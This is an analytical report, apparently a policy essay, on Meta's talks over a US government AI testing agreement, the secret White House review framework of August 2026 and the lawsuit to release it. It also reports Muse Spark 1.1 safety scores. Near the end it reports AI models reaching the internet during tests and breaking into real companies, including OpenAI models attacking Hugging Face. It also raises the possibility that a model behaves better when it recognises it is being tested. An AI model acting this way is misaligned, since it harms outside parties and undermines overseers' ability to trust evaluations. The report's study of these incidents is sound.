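Perhaps the question of an agreement had hardly come up before April, because government testers could download Llama without one. The Next Web observed that a government wanting early access to frontier models would naturally turn to a developer that had just released its flagship as a closed model. This explains the timing of the request.

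The dates are consistent with this explanation. Muse Spark was 11 weeks old when the request became public, and testers without Meta's help could reach it only through the Meta AI assistant, which added its own instructions and filters. Meta later opened a public programming interface for Muse Spark 1.1, allowing other software to send requests to the model. It released that version in the month before the July call.

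But testers could download a Llama model only after its release, when Meta could no longer recall it. The government therefore had at least as much reason to want an agreement with Meta in 2024 as in 2026. Having closed models did not lead other companies to sign quickly either. Google had been offering its closed Gemini models for more than two years when it signed in May 2026.

The date of the first email would largely settle how much timing explains the gap between Meta and its rivals. It explains most of the gap if officials first wrote to Meta after Muse Spark came out on April 8, but very little if they had been asking since the Llama years.

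### Secrecy and spending

The Next Web also suggested that a company investing as heavily as Meta has reasons to keep its newest designs to itself rather than show them to the government early. It added that Meta's AI operation had suffered a breach that "put training secrets at risk".

Meta spent $31.1 billion on capital expenditures in the second quarter of 2026, just over half of its $60.8 billion in revenue. Its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, was only $784 million. According to VectorShift's summary of the July call, Meta planned capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for the whole year.

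These figures show how much Meta was investing in AI, but they are weak evidence that it needed secrecy. Meta spent the money on servers, data centers and network equipment, which nobody can copy by testing a model. A competitor would be more interested in how Meta designs and trains its models. The breach reportedly endangered that kind of information, but The Next Web mentions the breach in only one line and doesn't say what happened or whether anyone took anything.

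A CAISI test should reveal little about how a model was made, because testers can use the model through a cloud service without seeing its weights, training data or code. But they learn what an unreleased model can do and roughly when it will be released, which would be useful to a competitor. They may also work with a version without safeguards that criminals would want. A company that had recently been breached might well insist on strict rules about who could see the results, especially since specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests. That could slow the talks, but it is hardly a reason to refuse an agreement altogether.

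OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed despite having equally valuable secrets. Zuckerberg's August essay is stronger evidence against this explanation. In it, he proposed that leading developers give the government "intermediate training checkpoints" (copies of a model saved partway through training) and lend it technical staff. A company mainly worried about officials seeing its newest work would be unlikely to offer them unfinished models. Zuckerberg may have changed his mind between June and August, and he did not specify whether officials would receive the weights or only use the model on the developer's servers. Still, his offer goes further than anything NIST has described in the CAISI agreements.

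Meta's edits to the confidentiality clauses of the draft agreement, if it made any, would show whether secrecy was a real obstacle.

### Room for open releases

Meta's plans for open-weight models may explain why it had not signed, though nobody quoted in the June coverage suggested this. At Muse Spark's launch, Meta had said it hoped to open-source future versions. On August 10, seven weeks after the request became public, it released Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer as a group of models designed to run on a laptop. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would also publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Meta was probably preparing at least some of these releases while its policy team was talking to the Commerce Department.

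An agreement could be a greater burden on a developer that plans to publish its model's weights. Suppose CAISI finds, two weeks before launch, that a model gives real help with making a biological weapon. The developer of a closed model can add a stricter filter and launch on schedule. Users of an open-weight model can remove the filter, so its developer has to retrain the model, hold back the weights, or publish them knowing that the government has seen the danger. No known term of the agreements would forbid publication, but publishing would put the developer in an uncomfortable position.

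In his essay, Zuckerberg wants the government to see new models early so that it can fix systems vulnerable to hacking before the public gets the same tools. A head start is less useful against biological weapons, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. For these weapons, Zuckerberg would rather control physical materials and speed up the development of cures, while AI companies continue to reduce the risks in their models. He argues that there are few precedents to show how likely such attacks are, and that developers should adjust their strategy if harmful examples start to appear. CAISI takes the opposite approach, testing models for biological dangers before anyone has been hurt.

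In its own tests, Meta had rated Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. A government test could have confirmed that rating, and Meta hoped to publish later versions of the model. The company also had a commercial interest in not committing itself. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* notes that flexible American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

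However, OpenAI and Google have published open-weight models alongside their closed ones, and both signed. The August framework reportedly excluded open-weight models, but it is separate from the CAISI agreement and did not exist in June. Better evidence would be a clause in Meta's draft about open releases, or a record of whether Meta gave CAISI the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 before publishing it.

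### Unsettled rules and the order against Anthropic

Mickle and colleagues reported that the leadership and standards of the new federal reviews were still unsettled. A cautious company might not have wanted to sign anything until they were settled.

That uncertainty concerned the June order, though, not CAISI's agreements, so it could have affected Meta only if the company expected the two systems to merge. That was reasonable to worry about, because if CAISI won the role it wanted in the new reviews, a company that had agreed to one kind of test might be expected to accept another. The order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement would have reassured Meta's lawyers less than it might seem, because the government had just used a different law to restrict Anthropic's models.

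The fact that Meta's rivals signed is a strong counterargument to the concern about secrecy, but a much weaker one to the concern that cooperating might not protect a company's products. All five rivals had signed by May 5, before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on June 12. Of the six companies, only Meta was deciding whether to sign after seeing that a company could cooperate with government testers and still lose its best product for weeks. On June 23, two people with knowledge of the talks could not say who would have to approve the return of Anthropic's model.

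Waiting would not have solved the problem, since export controls could apply to Meta whether or not it signed. The White House also did not publish clear rules that summer, and it had still not released its August framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Brennan's "soon" was very optimistic if Meta planned to wait for the published rules.

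Emails from before and after June 12 could test this explanation. If the talks were nearly finished in early June and Meta then began asking new questions, the order against Anthropic would be the obvious cause.

### Opposition to a fixed review period

Zuckerberg dislikes reviews that might delay a release. In his August essay, he warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. He preferred close collaboration between developers and the government to a "rigid process and review timeline" applied in every case. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reads his checkpoint proposal as an alternative to letting the government screen models for up to a month.

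The proposal is meant to save time by starting the government's work earlier. Testers who receive a checkpoint during training can look for dangerous abilities and begin repairing vulnerable systems while the developer finishes the model. If they start only when the model is nearly finished, the developer may have to choose between waiting for them and launching without their results. The drawback is that the checkpoint differs from the model the public will get. Later training can add abilities, and developers usually train in most of the refusals towards the end, so a test of an early version cannot show whether the final safeguards work. It can still give useful information about abilities, and Meta itself used a version of Muse Spark without alignment training for some of its weapons tests.

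Zuckerberg accepted that delaying to reduce new risks might be safer when American developers are more than a few months ahead. He also thought the government might need a head start in using advanced systems.

Meta's spending is more consistent with a wish to avoid delay than with a wish for secrecy. At its second-quarter rate, the company was investing about $2.4 billion a week, and releasing a model earlier could let it start earning a return sooner. But Meta held $90.3 billion in cash and marketable securities, and the same infrastructure supports its advertising business, so it could have afforded to delay one model by a few weeks.

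Zuckerberg apparently opposed a review system before the government made its request to Meta. Kahn (2026) wrote in May that Zuckerberg and David Sacks had played a key role in lobbying Trump not to sign the first version of the executive order. Semafor's sources said the industry's appeal worked because officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office were sympathetic. Meta disputed the timing of Zuckerberg's call, and a source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Zuckerberg's reported objections are evidence of what he thought, even if he had no influence on the decision.

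Zuckerberg made a similar case in August, when officials were considering an independent body to review advanced models before release. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory organization for American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the idea. Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Trump called Zuckerberg in the week of August 17 and that Zuckerberg made his opposition clear. The headline links the words "even a month" to this private call, but the article quotes them from the public essay. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that he did not ask Trump to drop the plan, and argued that the body's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach.

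Zuckerberg helped to create the White House's voluntary safety pledge of September 29. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the pledge to one of his conversations. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then drafted the text. Meta had also signed voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024, though it refused the EU code. Its record suggests that it is willing to make commitments to governments but objects to particular terms. Microsoft was also selective. It had a CAISI agreement and attended the September event but did not sign the pledge.

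None of this is about the CAISI agreement, which, as far as anyone outside knows, has no fixed review period and gives the government no power to delay a release. The agreement gives the government early access to models, which Zuckerberg says he wants it to have. His views would explain a refusal to sign only if the unpublished text contained a waiting period, or if he expected one to follow. They are also hard to reconcile with Brennan's statement that Meta hoped to sign soon, unless the company did not mean it.

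### An ordinary negotiation

Commerce Department spokesperson Ben Kass called the story "not unusual". Judging by the known dates, Meta was not far behind Google, Microsoft and xAI, which had signed only seven weeks before the Times report. The length of those companies' negotiations is not public, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether Meta was slow. CAISI had also recently renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The terms could evidently change, which gave Meta's lawyers a reason to ask for changes.

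Kass had an interest in making the talks sound routine. Four people described the request to the Times, which reported that it was unclear whether the two sides would reach an agreement. Both facts suggest at least some friction. Kuo called the talks "tense," but Kuo was summarizing the Times, which did not use the word, so the description adds no evidence.

A bigger weakness of the "negotiation" explanation is that it doesn't identify what the two sides disagreed about. The unsettled details could have concerned confidentiality, open-weight releases, the connection with the June order, or a more routine matter, such as who pays for the computing power. Signing quickly on the same terms as everyone else would have suggested that there was no serious disagreement. The longer Meta went without signing, the less convincing the negotiation explanation would become.

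### Which explanations have the best evidence

Ordinary negotiation is the best-supported explanation because it is the only one based on statements from named people on both sides, but it is also the least informative. The timing of Muse Spark's release has the next strongest support. The dates are well documented and help explain why the government turned to Meta in the spring of 2026, but not why the agreement was still unsigned in late June.

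Zuckerberg's opposition to fixed reviews ranks third among the explanations. The direct evidence of his views concerns other systems, and most of it dates from after June. The unsettled rules rank just below. There was real confusion in Washington, and the timing of the order against Anthropic could have made Meta hesitate, but nobody at the company is known to have mentioned either as a reason.

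Meta's plans for open weights are a weaker explanation, since the plans are on record but their connection to the agreement is only inferred. Secrecy is the weakest explanation, because companies with just as much to hide had already signed, the tests reveal little about how a model was built, and Zuckerberg soon offered the government models that Meta had not finished training.

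## The review framework of August 2026 and the dispute over its secrecy

While Meta was negotiating with the Commerce Department over CAISI testing, the White House was writing the framework for the separate review that Trump had ordered on June 2. It met its August 1 deadline, then refused to publish the framework. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous people who attended or heard about a briefing. A lawsuit has also revealed the document's title, date and length, and some evidence of how the government clears the organizations that get new models early.

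### From the July talks to the August briefing

At the start of July, officials and AI companies were negotiating voluntary standards for releasing new models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use advanced models in the United States and abroad. An announcement was thought possible within a week, but it took a month.

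The government was already reviewing models before it had a finished procedure. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI went through such reviews in June and early July, and that Google said on July 21 it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror the evaluations already under way.

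The same three companies commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. There is no public record of what changes they wanted or whether officials accepted them. Semafor reported on the morning of August 4 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework. That report probably refers to the final version. Meta is not known to have commented on the draft.

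On Monday, August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry about next steps had begun. The official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

White House staff briefed companies the next day. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with various smaller companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, also listed Google. But one of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies attended, and Semafor reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. Perhaps a few small companies attended,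 but none are named in these reports.

Nolan also wrote that the companies at the meeting "agreed to the proposed arrangement". Other accounts describe only a briefing, and Semafor's sources were still worried about which companies would opt in. Attendance is therefore weak evidence that Meta or any other company had joined the arrangement.

Officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so even these companies relied largely on memory. Semafor reported that officials told the companies the text would stay private, and that the White House would hold a public event later in August to promote it.

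### The reported terms

Most of the known terms come from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relied on several people briefed on the August 4 meetings. The 30-day limit and the trusted partners also appear in the June order. The other terms in the table are known only from press reports.

| Reported term | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | What counts as "state-of-the-art" or a "national security risk" |
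| It leaves out open-weight models and does not restrict them after release | Whether officials will add them later |
| Companies should submit models as close to launch as possible | What happens if a model changes during the review |
| The government can have a model for up to 30 days before release | How long reviews take in practice |
| Models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them | Whether the developer or the government runs these environments |
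| Employees have limited access during the review | Whose employees, and how limited |
| Officials from several parts of the administration take part | Which agencies, and who has the final say |
| Trusted partners get early access | Who they are, and whether they include foreign governments |

The reported definition of a covered model doesn't quite match the June order, which covers models based on their hacking abilities and has no exemption for open-weight models. The "national security risks" in the reported definition could also include help with biological weapons. Unless the sources were summarizing loosely, the framework may therefore cover more kinds of risk than the order but exempt open-weight models. For example, Muse Spark's biological and chemical risks might bring it under the framework but not the order.

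Companies also seem to have found the definition unclear. One of Axios' sources said in September that the government was basically telling developers they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the George W. Bush administration, said no one had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

Reviewing a model close to launch avoids the main drawback of Zuckerberg's checkpoint proposal, because testers can examine the final safeguards. But the developer has less time to fix a serious problem and may be more reluctant to delay the launch.

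A review that starts a month before launch would also probably come too late to prevent incidents with models that may already be dangerous inside the company. In July, OpenAI's models, at least one of them unreleased, escaped a closed testing environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that two models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

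The limit on employees' access could help somewhat. Nolan takes it to mean that a company's staff could not freely use their new model during the review, and notes that many earlier proposals ignored internal use. Lawyers for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing to obtain the text, read it the same way in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). But Axios wrote only that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, this may be the most burdensome term for developers, because they use their newest models for programming and research.

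Axios reported in September that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by unreleased models. Congress had not passed a law on such reports, and the state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Asked about the gap, a White House official said only that the administration was still working with industry to implement the framework.

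### How the framework differs from a CAISI agreement

A CAISI agreement is between a company and one government office, covers several kinds of risk, and continues after a model's launch. The August framework applies to individual models that qualify, and its known terms all concern the period before release. It also gives the government a role in deciding which organizations get a model early. NIST's description of the CAISI agreements includes no such role.

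CAISI often tests model versions with reduced or no safeguards, but companies in the framework are supposed to submit something close to the finished product. They might also provide a version without safeguards, though none of the reports mentions this.

Both texts are secret, but NIST has published more about the CAISI agreements than the White House has about the framework.

There is no public evidence that one arrangement replaces the other. NIST still lists voluntary agreements with developers among the renamed office's duties. A company could apparently sign a CAISI agreement without ever submitting a model under the framework, or submit models without signing an agreement. The agreement the government wanted from Meta in June would not by itself have committed the company to the August framework.

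In practice, the same people may do some of the work. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the voluntary reviews took place within the Commerce Department, which had already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CAISI and BIS, the export control office, both belong to that department, and Curi does not say which was in charge. If CAISI was, a company with an agreement would already know the testers and their procedures, but under BIS, companies would be volunteering their models to the office whose powers the department had used against Anthropic.

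### The government's reasons for secrecy

The June order classifies the process for measuring a model's hacking abilities. This secrecy is easy to defend, because attackers could learn from the tests which techniques the government fears most. A developer that knew the tests could also train its model to score well, or to score badly and stay below the threshold. Some critics accept this argument. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

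The order neither classifies the framework itself nor requires its publication, so the White House was free to withhold the text. The official who spoke to Axios on August 3 said that just because things were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark does not explain why the White House wanted to withhold the text.

Mitchell reports that people defended the secrecy on grounds of national security and because the document was still evolving. Scott Kupor, co-chair of a task force on AI policy that Trump set up in the fall, made a related argument to Curi. He said the worst approach would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that have unintended consequences. AI does change quickly enough to make fixed thresholds a problem. But agencies can publish rules with a warning that they may change, and they often revise rules after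 publishing them. NIST asked for public comments on a draft guide to AI testing in November.

Confidentiality is a better reason for withholding details of individual reviews than for withholding a general description of the procedure. Officials learn about a developer's unreleased products, and a list of trusted partners would reveal some of its customers and could show hackers where to find a powerful model. A general description seems unlikely to expose any of this.

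### Whether secret rules can protect the public

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules on AI, called the framework a rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. In a separate statement, the group compared AI with banking, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation.

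The comparison is useful because American bank regulation is partly secret too. Examiners keep their reports on individual banks confidential, but the rules are public. The White House could likewise publish what companies agree to do and keep the results for each model private.

A defender of the framework could reply that banks must follow the rules set for them, whereas AI companies volunteer, so there are no violations to define. This reply works only if companies can refuse, and critics who describe the system as a form of licensing dispute that they can.

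A secret review can still make a model safer, because the government could find a serious flaw and the developer could fix it without the public knowing. But nobody outside could tell if the testing was poor. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, said in an interview the institute republished that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". This criticism goes further than Chilson's, because answering it would require disclosing something about the classified tests.

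On September 9, a coalition of 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. The coalition included the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive groups Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the organizations accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but they want to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that Congress needs this information to write its own rules.

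That concession makes the request harder to reject on security grounds. It does not settle which details should stay secret, since "standards" could include the threshold the government is withholding. But much of what the coalition wants disclosed, such as how a company applies and who reviews its model, would do little to help an attacker.

### Smaller developers and open-weight models

Semafor reported concerns in the industry that companies that missed the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. According to Axios' sources, many companies with less advanced models would probably fall outside it anyway. But without a clear definition, a developer whose next model is much stronger cannot be sure whether the framework covers it.

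The larger companies also had a chance to influence the rules. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argued that the secrecy favors the companies that have read the rules. The coalition warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to oversee it. The comments on the draft give this concern some basis but do not show that the three companies used them to hurt smaller rivals. Officials also needed advice from the developers of the models they planned to review.

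Nolan reports that some developers of open-weight models fear customers will prefer closed models because the government has "approved" them. Open-weight developers were also unsure whether they could submit their own models voluntarily, or what it would mean if they did.

The counterargument is that developers left out of the framework avoid a review and can release models faster, which could help them catch up. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the customer. A bank might insist on a model that the government has examined, while a small software company might care more about price. The government is not known to issue any formal approval, but developers can advertise their cooperation, as Google did in July. So far there is no public evidence that customers have switched developers because of the reviews.

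The exclusion also affects security. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said there is a "huge overlap" between the best open-source models and the best Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the framework could unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies.

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, because it depends on developers cooperating before release, and that restricting the use of those models was a separate issue. Hoefer is right that a voluntary American review would do little about a Chinese laboratory that has no reason to take part. CAISI can test Chinese models after release without anyone's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2.

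But this does not explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight models. Their developers could cooperate, and a review before release would be especially valuable because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. If the aim is to find dangerous abilities in time to act on them, the exemption is hard to justify.

There are political and economic reasons for exempting open-weight models. Chan thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed-model companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, had staff at the August 4 meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before, but none of the reports shows that he obtained the exemption.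 The exemption may not last, as Mitchell's sources said officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

### Who should run the reviews

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objects to the security agencies' role. She told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Because Congress would create the framework by law, a later president could not replace it with a new executive order.

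The best argument for the NSA is that its staff know how governments break into computer networks, and much of that knowledge is secret. Curi's report also suggests that a civilian department, Commerce, was already managing the reviews, so the security agencies may have had less control than Trahan feared. But civilian control would not guarantee openness. CAISI is a civilian office, and in June Senator Budd's office released a letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Trahan's proposal would need to explicitly require publication to solve the problem she describes.

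The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, proposed smaller changes in October. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the June order lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide whether a model meets it. With no outside check, mistakes could go unnoticed.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These organizations already do technical work for the government, have secure facilities, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the benchmarks could stay classified.

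Another review step would take time, but Liu considers the delay manageable because the centers already have the contracts, staff and facilities they need. A bigger weakness is that the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already funds much of their work. The assessors would be independent of the AI companies but less so of the NSA, whose judgment they would be checking. They could still catch technical errors, which is the proposal's main purpose.

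Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A hospital network or electricity company could then see whether it qualifies for early access and challenge a decision that seems to favor a competitor. The government could publish the criteria without naming the partners it has chosen.

### The lawsuit over the text

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four government bodies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It also asked for the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the program. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order a response by the end of September.

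In mid-September, the White House science office released 132 pages, but officials had blacked out almost everything, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The framework itself had not been published by September 10, according to CBS News, or by October 13, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

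On October 30, the government refused to release the text. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. It is unclear from public accounts whether the government had promised to hand over the documents or only to respond by a certain date.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page Word document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Seven pages leave little room for detailed procedures, so even a full release might leave many of the critics' questions unanswered.

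Another 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17, identifying trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. These messages are some of the best evidence of how the process works. A developer apparently submits a customer list, and the government says which customers may have the model. The first message is dated one day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, so officials were using a version of this procedure before they finished the framework.

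One of the government's legal grounds for withholding the framework is the FOIA exemption for national security, which applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the White House official's August remark about unclassified material, which implied that the framework was not classified. Protect Democracy's lawyers made the same point, noting that officials had shown it to private companies. Either the government classified the document later, or the official's remark was misleading.

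The government also cites an exemption that protects internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, told Mitchell that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". The protection for deliberations generally covers advice given before a decision, so it is a poor fit for a document that the White House had called complete, though it would fit better if the framework really was still a draft. Whether presidential privilege applies depends on who wrote the document and for whom.

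To withhold the customer lists, the government relies partly on an exemption for confidential business information. That claim looks stronger, because a developer could reasonably expect officials not to reveal who its customers are.

The remaining record is a draft executive order dated May 24, three days after Trump canceled the first signing. The government cited it in response to the request for documents on the framework's legal authority. Protect Democracy had argued that the program has no legal authority. A truly voluntary program needs very little legal authority, so the lack of a more formal document would matter mainly if officials began treating the review as compulsory.

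Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of November 6, and none was publicly known by early December 2026. The White House had not published the framework either. Kupor's task force had 120 days to work on AI policy, which would take it into early 2027. Kupor told Curi that one possible outcome was dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

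## Whether Meta joined, and what its later models showed

There is no known report that Meta signed a CAISI agreement between June 24 and early December 2026. The latest dated account of the talks, *Meta isolé face au durcissement du contrôle des IA aux États-Unis* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, described Meta on June 25 as still in discussions with Washington. It summarized earlier New York Times reporting and added no new information. Neither Meta nor the Commerce Department appears to have publicly updated Francis Brennan's statement of June 23 that Meta hoped to sign "soon".

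If Meta had signed an agreement, it would have had good reason to announce it, since the news would have ended talk that it was the last holdout. Microsoft had published a post about its own agreement, and NIST had announced new agreements in 2024 and in May 2026. The lack of an announcement therefore suggests that Meta did not sign, but doesn't prove it. NIST never said when it renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could have handled one with Meta just as quietly.

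Meta did sign a separate White House safety pledge on September 29. Accounts of the pledge mention outside audits but not CAISI testing.

By November, an agreement might also have meant something different than in June. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the renamed testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. If Meta was still negotiating, its lawyers had a new reason to ask who would see the test results.

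### Whether Meta accepted the August framework

Meta attended the White House briefing on August 4, but two Fortune articles differ on what the companies did there. Forlini wrote that day that they had met to review the current draft, and that companies "may choose to participate". Nolan wrote two days later that the companies "agreed to the proposed arrangement".

Forlini's account is probably closer to Meta's position. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Axios later reported that officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the text. A large company's lawyers would be unlikely to approve a commitment within hours under those conditions. Both accounts could also be true if the companies accepted the plan in general but left the decision about submitting a particular model for later.

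The framework applies to one model at a time, so a company takes part by submitting a model. Google announced in July that it had given the government a model before release, but Meta is not known to have made a similar announcement. The government has withheld its messages clearing trusted partners for early access, and a message to Meta among them would show that the company was taking part.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and its hacking abilities

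Sixteen days after the Times report, Meta published safety results for a new version of its main model in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9. Meta could not rule out a "high" risk from hacking or from chemical and biological weapons if the model ran without safeguards. In April, it had reached the same conclusion about chemical and biological weapons, but had rated Muse Spark's hacking risk "moderate or lower" even without safeguards. With safeguards in place, Meta rated the new version "moderate or lower" in every area and released it.

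The table gives some of Meta's results, in percent.

| Test | What the score measures | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | hacking puzzles solved on the first attempt | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| CyberGym | success at finding flaws in real software | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| CyScenarioBench | success in simulated attack scenarios | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
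| Cyber Misuse Chat | harmful hacking requests that succeeded | not reported | 2.8 | 39.1 | 42.5 |
| Agentic Misalignment | scenarios in which the model took a harmful action | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The new version was much better at short puzzles but still failed almost every simulated attack scenario. It refused harmful hacking requests far more reliably than its rivals, but it also refused 5.7% of the harmless requests in the same test, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.5.

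The last row shows the biggest improvement, from harmful actions in nearly half of the scenarios to almost none. But a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, and Apollo Research had found that Muse Spark recognized tests unusually often. On a Google DeepMind test of how well a model understands its own situation, Meta's score rose from 29.3 to 55.1 between the two versions. Some of the improvement in behavior could therefore come from the later version being better at recognizing tests.

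Before the launch, Meta gave the model to "a small set of external users", whom it did not name in its account of the release decision. CAISI could have been one of them, but no public evidence shows that it was.

The hacking result strengthened the government's case for an agreement. In June, the most worrying finding about Meta's newest model had concerned biology and chemistry. By July, Meta itself was also unsure about hacking, the danger that had prompted the June order.

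### The break-in during a safety test

On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. The Information, which first reported the story, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

Meta attributed the incident to Irregular, the security company that had also tested Muse Spark before its April release. Meta said Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, inadvertently giving the model internet access. The model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta said it was investigating. It did not name the other company, but The Information reported that the model had altered that company's internal environment. Pearl (2026) noted in *Uh-Oh. Which Company's AI Model Is Reportedly a Hacker Now, Too?* that nobody outside knew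 what the model had been trying to do or how much damage it had done.

Irregular called it the same type of misconfiguration that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to Nolan, and emphasized that it was not a sandbox escape. A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running software that might do harm. Part of the barrier was missing, so the model didn't have to defeat it, as it would in an escape. The incident is therefore no evidence that Muse Spark 1.1 could break out of a properly closed environment.

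It is unclear from the public statements why the model attacked a real company once it was online. The exercise was reportedly a "capture the flag" test, in which the participant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of data, so the model was supposed to hack something. It may have mistaken the real company for part of the exercise, or it may have recognized the difference and carried on, which would be much more worrying.

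The incident is also a reason for caution in reading the July scores, because a model that had failed almost every simulated attack scenario still got into a real company's systems. One success doesn't show how often this would happen, but some real systems are much less well protected than others, and an attacker needs to find only one weak system.

CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted this as the third such case in recent weeks. Reuters reported that configuration errors let the Meta and Anthropic models get online, while OpenAI's agent, in the Hugging Face attack, reached the internet on its own through a previously unknown flaw. On August 4, OpenAI also published a report on a separate test by Irregular that went wrong because of a misconfiguration.

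### The senator's letter

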